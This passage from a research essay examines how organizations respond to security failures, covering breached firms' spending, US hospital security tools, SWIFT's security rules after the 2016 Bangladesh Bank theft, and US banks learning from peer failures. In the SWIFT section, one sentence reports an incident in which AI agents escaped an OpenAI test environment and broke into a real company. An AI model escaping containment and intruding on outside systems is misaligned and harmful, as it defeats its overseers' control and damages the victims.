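An organization pays nothing for a peer's breach and learns nothing directly from it about its own monitoring, so this evidence suggests that most peers will do little in response. A notorious breach could be different because its costs become public, and a security manager can then show the board the figure. But boards may discount another organization's costs, and the UK survey cannot show whether they do.

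### What breached firms cut back

A firm can spend more on security without modernizing its systems. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, matched breached firms with similar unbreached ones and found that breached firms raised the intensity of their IT investment but reduced their new IT investments. They explain that firms try to learn from a failure, but a threat also makes them cautious and attached to what they already know. Firms that valued innovation highly cut their new investments less.

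This caution could help or harm security. A company that starts fewer projects gives attackers fewer unfamiliar systems to exploit, but it may also put off replacing an old system that nobody can secure.

A preference for the familiar also appears in the choice of suppliers. In the ransomware study, Hajizada and colleagues found that attacked firms moved further than unattacked ones towards products from the largest vendors and from vendors that sell several kinds of security product. Part of this was catching up, since attacked firms started with fewer products from these multi-product vendors (0.76 on average against 1.04) and both groups had a little over seven by 2022. Choosing a well-known supplier may be sensible, and it is also easy to defend to a board. DiMaggio and Powell expected this kind of imitation from managers who are uncertain what to do.

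Breached firms may also pay for security by cutting elsewhere. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, studied 355 US listed firms from 2004 to 2024. Research and development spending averaged 11% of sales, and it fell by two to three percentage points after a firm disclosed a breach. The fall was larger at high-technology firms. Singh and colleagues suggest that managers cut long-term projects to show investors that they are focused on stability. A peer's managers have no crisis of their own to justify such cuts, so they may find it harder to free money for security.

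### Whether the changes prevent another breach

*Learning from Digital Failures?* (2020) tested whether two responses to a breach made another breach less likely, using 8,760 US listed firms between 2005 and 2016. After a breach, firms were more likely to replace their chief technology officer and to sell subsidiaries in unrelated industries.

Replacing the chief technology officer had no significant effect on whether the firm suffered another breach, and the paper describes it as a largely symbolic response, perhaps a search for a scapegoat. This result does not undermine the appointments that Ashraf found at peer firms, because dismissing an executive is different from adding expertise.

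Selling unrelated subsidiaries did reduce the likelihood of another breach. The paper's explanation is that unrelated businesses tend to have different systems and routines, and a company with fewer of them can apply one standard everywhere. A simpler explanation is that a company with fewer businesses has fewer systems to attack, so its breaches could fall even if it learned nothing. Any weakness in the subsidiary also passes to the new owner. Peers are unlikely to copy this response, since few boards would sell a business because a competitor was breached.

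## Why the same security purchases protected some hospitals and not others

Buying security tools is a common response to a breach. US hospitals are a good place to study what the tools achieve, because a commercial database records which ones each hospital has. Angst and colleagues combined that database with public lists of data breaches. Their sample grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, about 80% of all US hospitals, and contained 938 breaches. They measured each hospital's security investment by counting up to ten kinds of tool, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, and averaging the count over the years.

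Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security tools suffered more breaches, the reverse of what they expected. In 2005 each additional tool was associated with about 41% higher odds of a breach (the chance that one happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the association did not weaken later. They suspected that this average combined two kinds of hospital, those that built the tools into daily work and those that merely owned them.

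### Sorting hospitals by their breach records

Angst and colleagues separated the two kinds with a *growth mixture model*, a statistical method for finding hidden groups among subjects followed over time.

Each hospital has a row of up to nine entries, one per year, showing whether it suffered a breach. An ordinary regression fits one curve to all the rows. A growth mixture model instead assumes that the rows come from several groups, each with its own curve, and that each hospital's group is unknown. The software starts with a guess for each curve and calculates the probability that each hospital belongs to each group. It then refits the curves, weighting the hospitals by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. A poor first guess can lead to poor estimates, so Angst and colleagues used 1,000 random starting points.

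Each group's curve has the form

log odds of a breach = (a + p × tools) + (b + q × tools) × years since 2005

Here *a* is the group's starting level, *b* is its yearly trend, *p* is the effect of one more tool in 2005, and *q* is the yearly change in that effect.

With two groups, the model produced one roughly flat curve and one that climbed steeply. Angst and colleagues called hospitals in the flat group substantive adopters and those in the climbing group symbolic adopters. A hospital with breaches in 2010, 2012 and 2013 would almost certainly fall in the symbolic group. A hospital with no breaches would probably fall in the substantive group, regardless of how it used its tools.

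### Seven traits of symbolic adopters

Angst and colleagues then compared the groups on seven traits they had not used in the grouping. The table gives the traits they reported for symbolic adopters and why they expected each one.

| Trait | Reason |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a smaller health system | Less visible to regulators and the press, fewer spare resources |
| Smaller hospital | The same |
| Older | Routines from the age of paper records, more outdated systems |
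| For-profit | Owners want quick returns, which security seldom gives |
| Faith-based | Religious mission takes priority over IT |
| Less entrepreneurial with IT | Late adopters buy technology to look respectable |
| Not a teaching hospital | None: they had predicted the opposite |

The argument from visibility is that large hospital systems cannot risk adopting security only for show, because regulators and journalists are more likely to look closely at them. Angst and colleagues cite research by Levin, who found that US hospitals facing active inspection were more likely to adopt a quality programme in earnest. They thought public interest in health data was too strong for a hospital to hide among the many members of a large system.

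A simpler explanation is that some hospitals had more resources. Buying a tool costs money once, but making it part of daily work requires training, technical support and staff time every year. Large hospital systems can spread those costs across their members and require them to train staff.

Angst and colleagues had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters because universities favour openness. When they found the opposite, they reasoned that research and training need thorough IT. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

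For-profit status had by far the strongest association with symbolic adoption, although the estimate is very imprecise. For-profit hospitals also tend to belong to large chains, which should make them less likely to be symbolic adopters. But the estimates imply that a hospital in a for-profit chain of 150 is still more likely to be a symbolic adopter than an otherwise similar independent non-profit, so the typical symbolic adopter need not have all seven traits.

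### What the tools did in each group

Hospitals with more security tools did not have fewer breaches, whether they were substantive or symbolic adopters. Among substantive adopters, each additional tool was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and this figure did not change significantly afterwards. Among symbolic adopters, an additional tool made no clear difference in 2005, but its association with breaches worsened by about 6% a year, reaching roughly 45% higher odds by 2013.

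The groups' estimated yearly chances of a breach nevertheless diverged widely. The last column of the table gives the difference for a hospital with an average number of tools.

| Year | Hospitals | Recorded breaches | Symbolic minus substantive, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,998 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 2006 | 4,071 | 202 | 1.5 |
| 2009 | 5,477 | 65 | 9.2 |
| 2011 | 5,613 | 135 | 20.2 |
| 2013 | 5,882 | 121 | 37.8 |

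Angst and colleagues conclude that substantive adoption prevents losses rather than improving performance, since the substantive group held steady while the other group got worse. But for a hospital with three tools, about three quarters of the difference between the groups' yearly trends comes from *b*, the trend unrelated to tools. The model therefore only weakly supports the idea that the same purchases worked in one group and failed in the other.

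One study uses the term *IT value point* for the moment when substantive adoption becomes more effective than symbolic adoption, and estimates that it takes at least a year to arrive. The delay is believable because new security tools disrupt work and staff make mistakes until they learn the new routines, but the evidence for it is thin. The model counts years from 2005 for every hospital, not from when each one installed a tool. The apparent early rise also coincides with a jump in recorded breaches from 9 to 202, and 2005 was the first year of the main public list of breaches.

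University accounts of the study differ on the early years. A University of Alberta article quotes Emily Block, a co-author, as saying that symbolic adopters have fewer breaches than substantive ones in the short term. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018), written for Notre Dame, reports only that the benefits of substantive adoption take time.

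The paper does not support Block's version. Symbolic and substantive adopters did not differ significantly in 2005, and symbolic adopters did significantly worse from 2006 onwards. The confusion may come from the 2005 figures for additional tools, which were associated with more breaches among substantive adopters but not among symbolic ones. Those figures compare hospitals within each group, not the two groups with each other. Only nine breaches were recorded in 2005, so no comparison for that year could show much.

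### Whether the two groups are real

The model grouped hospitals by their breach records, so it would have produced a group with rising breaches whether the cause was unused software, a change in what thieves wanted or bad luck. Angst and colleagues did not observe staff training or daily use of the software. They also did not observe hiring, which Bana and colleagues later treated as a sign of substantive adoption. The label "symbolic" is based on how well the seven traits match the theory.

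The climbing group must also be small. Only about 2.1% of hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, while the model gives members of that group at least a 37.8% chance of one. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that no more than about one hospital in twenty belonged to it. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* (Herle, Micali and colleagues, 2020), a guide to such models, mentions 5% as a size below which groups may not reappear in other data.

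Angst and colleagues also assumed that hospitals in a group differ only in their number of tools. Herle and colleagues warn against treating groups from models without individual variation as real types, because the software may be dividing up a continuous range. But the two groups in Angst and colleagues' study were well separated, and two groups fitted the data somewhat better than one.

A more serious problem is that the published traits of symbolic adopters may belong to the wrong group. In an appendix, Angst and colleagues print their software's output, in which the climbing group is class 1 and the flat group is class 2. The first comparison shows class 1 hospitals as larger, younger, more entrepreneurial with IT, more often teaching hospitals and less often for-profit, the opposite of the published list. A second version uses class 1 as the baseline, which reverses every sign, so it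 should describe class 2. The published traits come from this second version, so on the usual reading of such output they describe the hospitals whose record held steady.

The class labels may have been swapped by accident, because the software numbers the classes arbitrarily and can change the numbering between runs. The simple correlations in the same appendix also suggest a mix-up. Hospitals with more breaches tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.28), more entrepreneurial with IT (0.25) and teaching hospitals (0.22). That is hard to reconcile with breaches climbing in a group of small, cautious, non-teaching hospitals. If the labels are swapped, breaches rose fastest at large teaching hospitals, which have more records to lose and more people handling them. There would then be little reason to call their adoption symbolic.

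The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches adds to the uncertainty. When a health system had a breach, they generally recorded it for every member hospital, because most hospitals use an index that identifies patients across their whole system. This is defensible, but it counts one event many times, and the model may partly be sorting hospital chains by which ones happened to be breached.

The study also does not trace purchases to an initial incident, so it does not show whether hospitals bought tools because another hospital had suffered a breach, or whether tools bought for that reason were more likely to go unused.

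The study's best-supported finding is that hospitals with more security tools did not have fewer recorded breaches. Daily use remains a reasonable explanation for the difference between hospitals, but this study cannot establish it. The seven traits also do not reliably identify which organizations adopt symbolically.

### Encrypted laptops and insiders

Independent evidence on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, supports the same conclusion. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) covers 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Those with encryption software were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicized data loss in a given year, when the average chance was 1.9%.

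Hospitals with the most valuable records might be more likely both to buy encryption software and to lose data. To separate the effect of encryption from hospitals' other characteristics, Miller and Tucker used differences between state disclosure laws. Some of these laws excused organizations if the lost data were encrypted, which gave hospitals in those states an extra reason to buy the software. Encryption did not reduce losses even in this analysis.

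Part of the reason is that hackers caused only about 2% of the medical breaches in the data. The rest involved lost equipment, theft or fraud, much of it by insiders who already had access. In 2006 a thief took a laptop from a nurse's vehicle. It held the records of 28,400 patients of a Detroit hospital and was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may also become careless with equipment they believe is safe, but have no direct evidence of this. Their measure misses part of encryption's benefit because it counts a stolen laptop as a publicized loss even if nobody can read its contents. The data therefore don't show that encryption is useless.

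The pattern extends beyond hospitals. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which follows 260 US listed companies over eight years, finds that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company also becomes more aware of the threats and of its defences.

### Buying before a failure and after one

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied when organizations bought security tools rather than how they used them. Using a sample of 2,386 healthcare organizations over five years, they estimated how the rate of security failures changed with *proactive* investments, made before a failure, and *reactive* ones, made in response to a failure.

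Each unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower, while reactive spending made practically no difference. The pattern held for both the number of tools and their estimated cost. In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson attributes the result to learning, because an organization that invests before a failure has to look for its own weak points, whereas one that has just had a failure tends to repair what went wrong.

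The contrast between proactive and reactive spending is uncertain, because the margin of error on reactive spending includes a benefit nearly as large as the one for proactive spending. Organizations that buy early may also be better run in other ways. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, but their correction relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

Kwon and Johnson's results seem to contradict those of Angst and colleagues, who found no benefit from security tools on average. Part of the reason may be that the two teams counted breaches and tools differently. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with a breach and Angst and colleagues identified 515, largely because Angst and colleagues included the other members of an affected hospital system. Kwon and Johnson also left out fingerprint and iris scanners, spyware filters and single sign-on,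 which gives staff access to several computer systems with one login.

Averaging each hospital's tools over nine years could also distort the results. If hospitals buy tools after a breach and those tools do little, the average will link tools with breaches even when early purchases help. Angst and colleagues tested for this by relating tools in one year to breaches in later years, and reported that the results barely changed.

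Where a law pushed organizations to act, about three quarters of the benefit of proactive security spending disappeared. Kwon and Johnson infer that voluntary investment does more good, presumably because an organization under a mandate buys what the rule requires rather than what would fix its own weaknesses. The law itself was still associated with a lower failure rate in the same model, so this does not make mandates harmful.

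A hospital can also comply with security rules without becoming more secure. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. The same doubt applies to banks' attestations about their controls.

A hospital that buys intrusion detection because hackers got into the hospital across town is investing proactively rather than reactively by Kwon and Johnson's definition, because it is acting before any failure of its own. But if the benefit of proactive investment comes from searching for one's own weaknesses, a hospital that only copies its neighbour's purchases may get little of it.

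## Banks and the SWIFT security rules after the Bangladesh Bank theft

US hospitals largely chose their own security tools, and outsiders could not easily tell whether staff used them. Banks had less freedom after thieves robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. SWIFT, the network that carries payment orders between banks, set security rules for all its users and required each user to report every year on whether it followed the rules. Ten years later, the rules are still in force and have become stricter.

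### The theft

Bangladesh Bank kept money in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The thieves sent the New York bank orders to pay out about $951 million and got away with $81 million. They sent the orders over SWIFT (now usually written Swift), a user-owned cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. Swift delivers messages for the receiving bank to act on and holds no money itself.

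Dhavase (2022), in *SWIFT's Customer Security Program*, traces the break-in to an email from a fictitious job applicant. One employee downloaded the applicant's CV and cover letter, which contained malware. The attackers then spent nearly a year inside the bank's network, learning how it worked and collecting passwords. The bank lacked a basic firewall and connected its computers with second-hand switches, according to IBTimes UK's *Swift says more cyber thefts took place post Bangladesh Bank heist*.

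With stolen login details, the thieves could send orders that looked genuine to the network. In a speech that Swift (2016) published three months later, its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, stressed that nobody had broken into the network. Swift had an obvious interest in saying so, and some press reports said the thieves had infiltrated the network. But the details that Dhavase and IBTimes UK give also place the failure in the bank's own systems.

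Other banks had good reason to worry. Leibbrandt knew of at least two more cases in which thieves had used the same method, taking over a bank's payment system and disguising the confirmations that would have alerted its staff, so many banks might share the weakness. Poor security at one bank also directly endangered others, because a forged order sent from its system looks genuine to the bank that receives it.

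### From advice to yearly reports

Swift could not remove the weakness by repairing its own systems. Its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, announced a Customer Security Programme with five aims: sharing information about attacks, tightening requirements for customers' software, developing security audits for customers, helping banks spot unusual payments, and certifying outside suppliers. He also said that Swift was neither a regulator nor a policeman. But less than a year later, in April 2017, Swift introduced a list of security controls for every user.

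Swift sets the *mandatory* controls as a minimum for everyone and only recommends the *advisory* ones. It revises the list each year and often makes an advisory control mandatory, so the advisory controls show banks what it may require later. Dhavase counts 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls in the first version. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*.

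A bank that has to meet the 2026 rules goes through roughly these steps:

1. Swift publishes the new version in July 2025, which gives the bank a year to prepare before reporting opens.
2. The bank works out which controls apply to it. This depends on how it connects to Swift, for example whether staff type in every payment by hand or other software creates payments automatically.
3. It puts the controls in place, mainly on the computers that handle Swift messages, which it should keep separate from the rest of its network.
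4. Someone independent of the team that runs those systems assesses them. This can be the bank's own risk, compliance or internal audit department, or an outside firm.
5. Between July and December 2026 the bank submits its attestation, which covers each mandatory control, to an online registry that Swift runs.

Swift planned to require independent assessments starting with the 2020 attestations, but the requirement took effect only in 2021. Before then, banks could assess themselves. Institutions joining the network must attest before they can use it, according to Swift's *Attest to increase community transparency*.

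A bank's *counterparties*, the institutions it exchanges payment messages with, can check the registry to see whether the bank has attested to its security, and they can ask for the details. In 2016 the counterparty was the New York Federal Reserve, which received the forged orders. A bank in that position would want to know whether a sender protects its passwords before the next large order arrives. If the sender's security is weak, the counterparty can question its payments, ask for more evidence, or decline to do business with it.

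According to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, Swift doesn't disconnect a bank that admits it falls short, but counterparties can see the bank's status and Swift tells its financial supervisor. Swift itself says only that it "reserves the right" to tell the supervisor. A bank that submits no attestation breaks its contract with Swift. Banks therefore have a reason to report failures honestly, since an unfavourable attestation has milder consequences than none.

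### How many banks attest, and how many comply

Swift reported that 89% of its customers had attested by the end of 2017 and 91% by the end of 2019. Its *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) gave 89% for the end of 2021. The National Bank of Belgium, Swift's lead overseer, published later figures in its *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* reports of 2023 and 2024.

| End of year | Mandatory controls | Attested | Had an independent assessment | Reported meeting every mandatory control |
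|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 89% | not yet required | – |
| 2019 | 19 | 91% | not yet required | – |
| 2021 | 22 | 89% | over 94% of those attesting | – |
| 2022 | 23 | 87% | 96% | 79% of those attesting |
| 2023 | 24 | 86% | 93% | 84% (of all customers or of those attesting) |

(The control counts for 2022 and 2023 come from working backwards. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2024* gives 25 for 2024, and Swift made one more control mandatory in each of the 2023 and 2024 versions.)

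A bank can attest without complying with every control. One that reports three missing controls still counts towards the 91% for 2019. Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards* notes that banks had only to report their progress at the first deadline. Swift has sometimes blurred the difference. In its headline for 2019, it wrote that customers had attested "to their compliance". Its *2019 Annual Review* uses "level of compliance" in the text, but a caption attributes the same customers' 99% of traffic to "CSP-compliant customers".

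If 87% of customers attested in 2022 and 79% of those reported meeting every mandatory control, about 69% of all customers reported full compliance. The remaining 3,600 or so of the network's roughly 11,600 users had either not attested or had reported a gap.

The 84% full-compliance figure for 2023 is harder to interpret because it could be a share of all customers or only of those that attested. If it is a share of those that attested, about 72% of all customers reported full compliance. If it is a share of all customers, 98% of those that attested reported full compliance, which would be a sudden jump. The National Bank of Belgium describes compliance as in line with the two previous years, so 72% is more likely.

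Coverage looks better when measured by traffic, because customers that attest to their compliance send about 99% of Swift's messages. The others must mostly be small. But a thief needs only one weak bank, and a central bank that sends too few messages to affect the traffic figure much might still have a billion dollars in New York.

The share attesting fell by five percentage points between 2019 and 2023, while the number of mandatory controls rose from 19 to 24. The cost probably discouraged some small users from attesting. Swift identified over 1,100 users that only receive messages and so could hardly send a fraudulent order. From 2023 it let them attest without an independent assessment, which may explain part of the fall in independent assessments from 96% to 93%.

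Still, about a fifth of the institutions that attested in 2022 reported missing a mandatory control, knowing that counterparties and supervisors might see it. If attestation were only a formality, nearly all of them would have reported full compliance.

### Whether thefts fell

Later in 2016, Swift wrote privately to its customers about new theft attempts since June, some of them successful. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that Swift would not name the banks or say how much they had lost. By 2017, Swift was giving a more hopeful account. Stephen Gilderdale, who then ran the programme, said that banks had thwarted "a good number of recent attacks" and that counterparties had in some cases noticed and stopped suspicious messages, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Pressures Member Banks To Enhance Cybersecurity*.

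In 2019 Swift published a review of the three years since the theft, based on its investigations over the previous fifteen months. FF News' *SWIFT report gives new insights into cyber threats* summarizes the main findings. In most cases, Swift and the banks had identified the target before the attackers could create a fraudulent message. Individual fraudulent payments had shrunk from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million.

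Smaller payments are partly a sign of success. Stealing $81 million takes 41 payments of $2 million but 324 payments of $250,000, and every extra payment is another chance for somebody to notice. But thieves chose the smaller amounts because they attract less attention, and a bank can still lose a great deal if nobody is watching. Attackers had once sent orders at night or on holidays, when the bank was empty, but they now also sent them during working hours to hide among ordinary payments. They also used pairs of sending and receiving banks that had not dealt with each other for at least two years, which should make the payments easier to spot if a bank checks for it.

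Dhavase, citing Swift, reports that the amount of money targeted in attacks has fallen threefold since the programme began. This may be weak evidence that the programme worked. The Bangladesh theft was so large that, if the starting point includes it, the total would have fallen steeply even if banks had done nothing.

The later record is more impressive. Swift told its overseers that no customer had reported an incident involving a fraudulent message from 2021 through 2023. The National Bank of Belgium calls 2021 and 2022 the first such years since the programme began, which implies that thieves got fraudulent messages onto the network in earlier years. The count depends on banks reporting their own incidents, which they may prefer not to do. However, theft by payment order is harder to hide than theft of a customer database, because the money goes missing at one bank and turns up at another.

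Independent assessment probably doesn't explain why the record was clean from January 2021, because banks submitted their first assessed attestations only in the second half of that year. Some may have improved their systems earlier, though, because they knew an assessor was coming.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the programme, because no suitable comparison group exists. A difference-in-differences study would need similar banks that faced the same thieves but not the rules, but Swift imposed the rules on all its users by the same deadlines. Institutions outside the network don't send Swift messages, so thieves cannot rob them in this way. Comparing compliant and non-compliant banks would not isolate the programme's effect either, since a bank that meets every control is probably better run in other respects.

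A simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the rules, because much else changed in the same years. Swift also sent customers software updates and lists of technical traces that attackers leave behind. It sold a service that checks outgoing payments and can block them, and the number of customers using it more than doubled in 2019. Regulators in Europe and the United States pressed banks to improve their security. The thieves may also have moved on to easier targets.

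Swift could run a partial test with its own data, because some controls become mandatory for different kinds of user at different times. In 2026, for example, the rules begin to cover software that automatically passes payments from a bank's other systems to Swift. Swift could compare users that rely on such software with users that had already protected their connections. Because no fraudulent messages have been reported for three years, the researchers would have to count successful test attacks instead of thefts.

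### Why the rules lasted

Banks that send international payments depend on Swift and would find it hard to go elsewhere. After the Bangladesh Bank theft, Swift could therefore add security requirements to the contract terms for all its members, including those that thought themselves safe and those that joined years later. Most organizations have no comparable obligation to respond to a competitor's security failure. For example, no contract requires a hotel chain to change anything when a rival loses customer data.

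Because banks attest every year, the programme also depends less on anyone's memory of the theft. Leibbrandt, who announced it, was replaced as chief executive in mid-2019, and 91% of customers attested that December. Three different people led the programme between 2017 and 2022. The banks' security managers have surely changed as well, but attestations are still due at the end of each December.

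Swift can address new threats within the same cycle, without a new campaign. BDO reports that Swift, in its plan for attacks using advanced AI, urges banks to apply the existing controls faster and more consistently and adds no special ones. BDO cites several reasons for concern, including the incident in which AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into a real company.

Swift's owners and overseers supported the rules. The owners are banks, and the largest have the most to gain from better security at the many small banks that send them orders. The overseers are the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, and the National Bank of Belgium leads them. They could press Swift but not compel it, because their oversight rested on "moral suasion", as Vincent Versluys, a risk analyst at the Belgian bank, explains in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and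 Payment Services Report* (2025). A Belgian law passed in 2025 gives them enforceable powers over Swift from 2026, more than nine years after the programme was announced.

It is less clear how much letting counterparties see one another's attestations contributed. In early 2018 Swift said that this transparency was driving banks to attest and comply, because they wanted to prove their security to one another. That is plausible, and Deloitte says that users increasingly check a new partner's attestation before doing business with it. But neither gives figures on how often a bank looks at another's attestation, or how often it then refuses a payment or ends a relationship. The National Bank of Belgium says that overseers monitor how often users consult one another's attestations, but it doesn't give the numbers.

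Supervisors have been a weaker check than the rules suggest. Swift gave them access to the attestations of the banks they supervise, but the National Bank of Belgium noted two years in a row that they had used it less than expected. This was partly because it was hard to decide who should get access, since several authorities may supervise banks in one country. Swift can still report a non-compliant bank directly to its supervisor, but this is a greater threat if the supervisor already reads the attestations and asks about them.

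### A single check box

A bank can attest without becoming more secure. Meyer and Rowan would expect this of organizations that have to satisfy outsiders who rarely inspect them. Bottomline, a payments software company that makes money from the programme, urges customers in its guide *Swift Customer Security Programme* not to treat the programme as "a tick-box exercise". Since the 2023 version, a bank has been able to declare that it meets a control by ticking one box, with an optional space for comments. Swift made the change to match other security frameworks.

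The independent assessment is also more limited than an audit, which would test whether the controls had worked throughout a past period. Swift chose an assessment because it takes less time and money. About half of the assessed users rely on their own staff, who may be independent of the security team but still work for the same bank. Under certain conditions, a bank may also reuse the previous year's assessment if neither the rules nor its systems have changed much. The value of the audits that AI companies have promised will depend on the same choice between a quick assessment and a full audit.

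The rules are also narrow in scope, concentrating on the systems closest to Swift, while the attackers in Bangladesh first got in through an ordinary employee's computer. A bank can protect its payment computers well and still let thieves move through the rest of its network for a year. The narrow focus is defensible, because a strict barrier between the payment systems and the rest of the bank would have made the theft much harder. But the connections between them are an obvious way past that barrier, and protecting those connections is only now becoming mandatory. New connections must meet the standard from 2026, and BDO expects older ones to follow in the 2028 version.

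In 2017 Patricia Hines, an analyst at the research firm Celent, argued that Swift had failed to act quickly and that the attackers' software would keep working until Swift substantially changed its own code. Swift supplies some of the programs that banks run to connect to the network, so it shared more of the responsibility for their defences than the distinction between its network and their systems suggests.

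Swift has responded to the charge of box-ticking by adding checks. In 2022 it presented the independent assessment as a way to ensure that attestations were true. Each year it also requires some users, chosen at random or because it considers them risky, to hire an outside assessor. In 2023 it began certifying assessors because, according to the National Bank of Belgium, the quality of their work had been inconsistent and customers had asked for a list of assessors they could trust.

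Deloitte carried out more than 200 such assessments in 2025, and 80% of the large financial institutions failed at first. After repairs and a second assessment, 10% still failed. These figures need caution because Deloitte sells assessments, so it benefits if compliance sounds difficult, and its clients may not be typical. It also describes the 80% in two ways, once as institutions that failed and once as institutions that complied with none of the controls it assessed. The second description is hard to believe of large banks in the ninth year of attestations.

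Even if the true failure rate is much lower, the gap between the first and second assessments shows that banks corrected most of their faults once an assessor had pointed them out and a deadline was near. These banks had presumably attested to their compliance for years, and Deloitte attributes the faults mostly to changes in the banks' own systems and in the rules. Before 2021, banks could have reported full compliance in the registry despite many of the same faults, because the rules did not require an independent assessment.

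## What US banks learned from the failures of other banks

Swift's security rules reached every bank on its network because a contract imposed them. Supervisors set rules for US banks too, but when large numbers of banks failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, usually because of bad loans, the surviving banks had to work out for themselves what to learn from the failures. Their record is useful for studying vicarious learning because there were many failures in many places, and because a bank's survival is harder to fake than compliance with a security control.

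### Counting closures and narrow escapes

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether US commercial banks became more likely to survive as other institutions got into trouble. They distinguished failures from near-failures, trouble in a bank's own geographic market from trouble elsewhere, and trouble at banks from trouble at *thrifts*, savings institutions that lent mainly to home buyers. If exposure to one kind of event made a bank less likely to fail later, they took this as a sign that the bank had learned something useful from it.

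*Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) shows how researchers measure bank failures and near-failures. In a near-failure, a bank's performance falls so far that failure looks imminent, then later rises back above an acceptable level. The CAMEL rating, an index of financial soundness widely accepted in the banking industry, measures both the decline and the recovery. A bank counts as failed if it closes, or if another bank takes it over with financial help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits.

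This later study followed 2,696 banks founded between 1984 and 1998. By the end of 1998, 259 had failed, 905 had left the sample through mergers and acquisitions not counted as failures, and 1,532 were still open. Nobody knows whether an acquired bank would have failed later, so the study counts it as surviving until its sale and excludes it afterwards. It then estimates how likely an open bank is to fail in the next period, allowing for its age. A troubled bank that finds a buyer without the FDIC's help may count as sold rather than failed, so some of the 905 could effectively have been failures.

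Kim and Miner found that local failures and near-failures helped banks survive more than distant ones did, whether they happened to other banks or to thrifts. Near-failures of other banks helped more than failures did, but near-failures and failures of thrifts helped equally.

The advantage of local events makes sense, because a banker hears more about nearby trouble and lends into the same property market. Distance matters less to an attacker on the internet. For a company worried about break-ins, the most relevant peer may be one on another continent that runs the same software.

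### What a survivor can show

Suppose two banks in one town lend too much to property developers. One closes. The other stops lending to developers, raises new capital, replaces its head of lending and recovers. Nearby banks can learn about the danger of lending to developers from either case, but the second also shows them steps that came before a recovery.

Kim and colleagues call this an apparent working solution and add that the contrast between the bad period and the good one helps people see what changed. Managers also like to talk about a crisis they overcame, but bankruptcy carries a stigma. After a closure, there may be nobody left with a reason to explain what happened.

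The result for thrifts fits this account. Thrifts had different customers and loans from banks, so the steps that rescued a thrift might not have suited a bank. A thrift's recovery would then have been about as useful to a bank as a thrift's closure, as a warning of trouble in the local market.

But the recovery may have come from something other than these steps, such as rising property prices. Neighbours can see the bank that raised capital and survived, and may forget another that raised capital and closed anyway. Kim and colleagues warn that managers tend to credit whatever they did before things improved.

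Victims of a break-in usually survive it, so they resemble a bank that recovered from a crisis more than one that failed. Bangladesh Bank, for example, continued operating after the 2016 theft and could explain what it had changed. But victims may not share this, since a company facing lawsuits has reason to keep its repairs private.

### Other reasons a bank might survive

A bank's survival is indirect evidence that it learned from other banks' failures. It doesn't show which practices the bank changed, or whether it changed any, so the researchers' conclusion depends on ruling out other reasons why banks near troubled institutions stayed open.

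The local economy is the most obvious confounder when comparing what banks learned from other banks' failures and near-failures. When a region's economy improves, distressed banks recover and healthy banks become safer. A place with many near-failures and few failures may just be a place where times got better, and its other banks might have survived even if they had ignored their neighbours. A regional slump would widen the same gap by closing some banks and weakening the rest, which makes failures look less instructive than they were. Researchers can adjust for local conditions only as far as their data capture them.

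The thrift result is some evidence against this explanation. Thrifts lent in the same towns, so their recoveries should also have signalled better times, and banks should have appeared to gain more from a thrift's near-failure than from its failure, but they did not. This isn't conclusive, because thrifts depended heavily on home loans and interest rates, so their recoveries may be a weaker sign of local business conditions.

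Competition is a weaker alternative explanation. When a bank fails, its customers move to other banks, which should make those banks stronger, while a bank that recovers keeps its customers. If competition explained the result, failures would help neighbouring banks more than near-failures do, but Kim and Miner found the opposite.

### One event or many

Banks in that period could learn from many failures and near-failures, and a single salient incident may teach much less. In the later study, Kim and colleagues examined what banks learned from their own recoveries and found that the first few did harm. Recoveries improved a bank's chances of survival only after it had been through a certain number of them.

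The researchers' explanation is that a bank can easily misread a single narrow escape. A bank that survived one cash shortage by selling loans may try to do so again in a crisis when nobody wants its loans. Early success can also mislead. A manager at a small Californian bank told the researchers that lending to new immigrants had gone so well at first that the bank focused on those customers for years, and only later judged the strategy risky. Banks that had experienced both success and recovery learned more from each, presumably because they could compare the two.

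These results concern a bank's own experience, but the problem should be worse for outsiders, who know less about what happened. Even if a thousand companies read the same incident report, they are all learning from one incident. Kim and colleagues also note, citing earlier research, that a vivid outcome is likely to change what an organization does even when the organization draws the wrong lesson from it.

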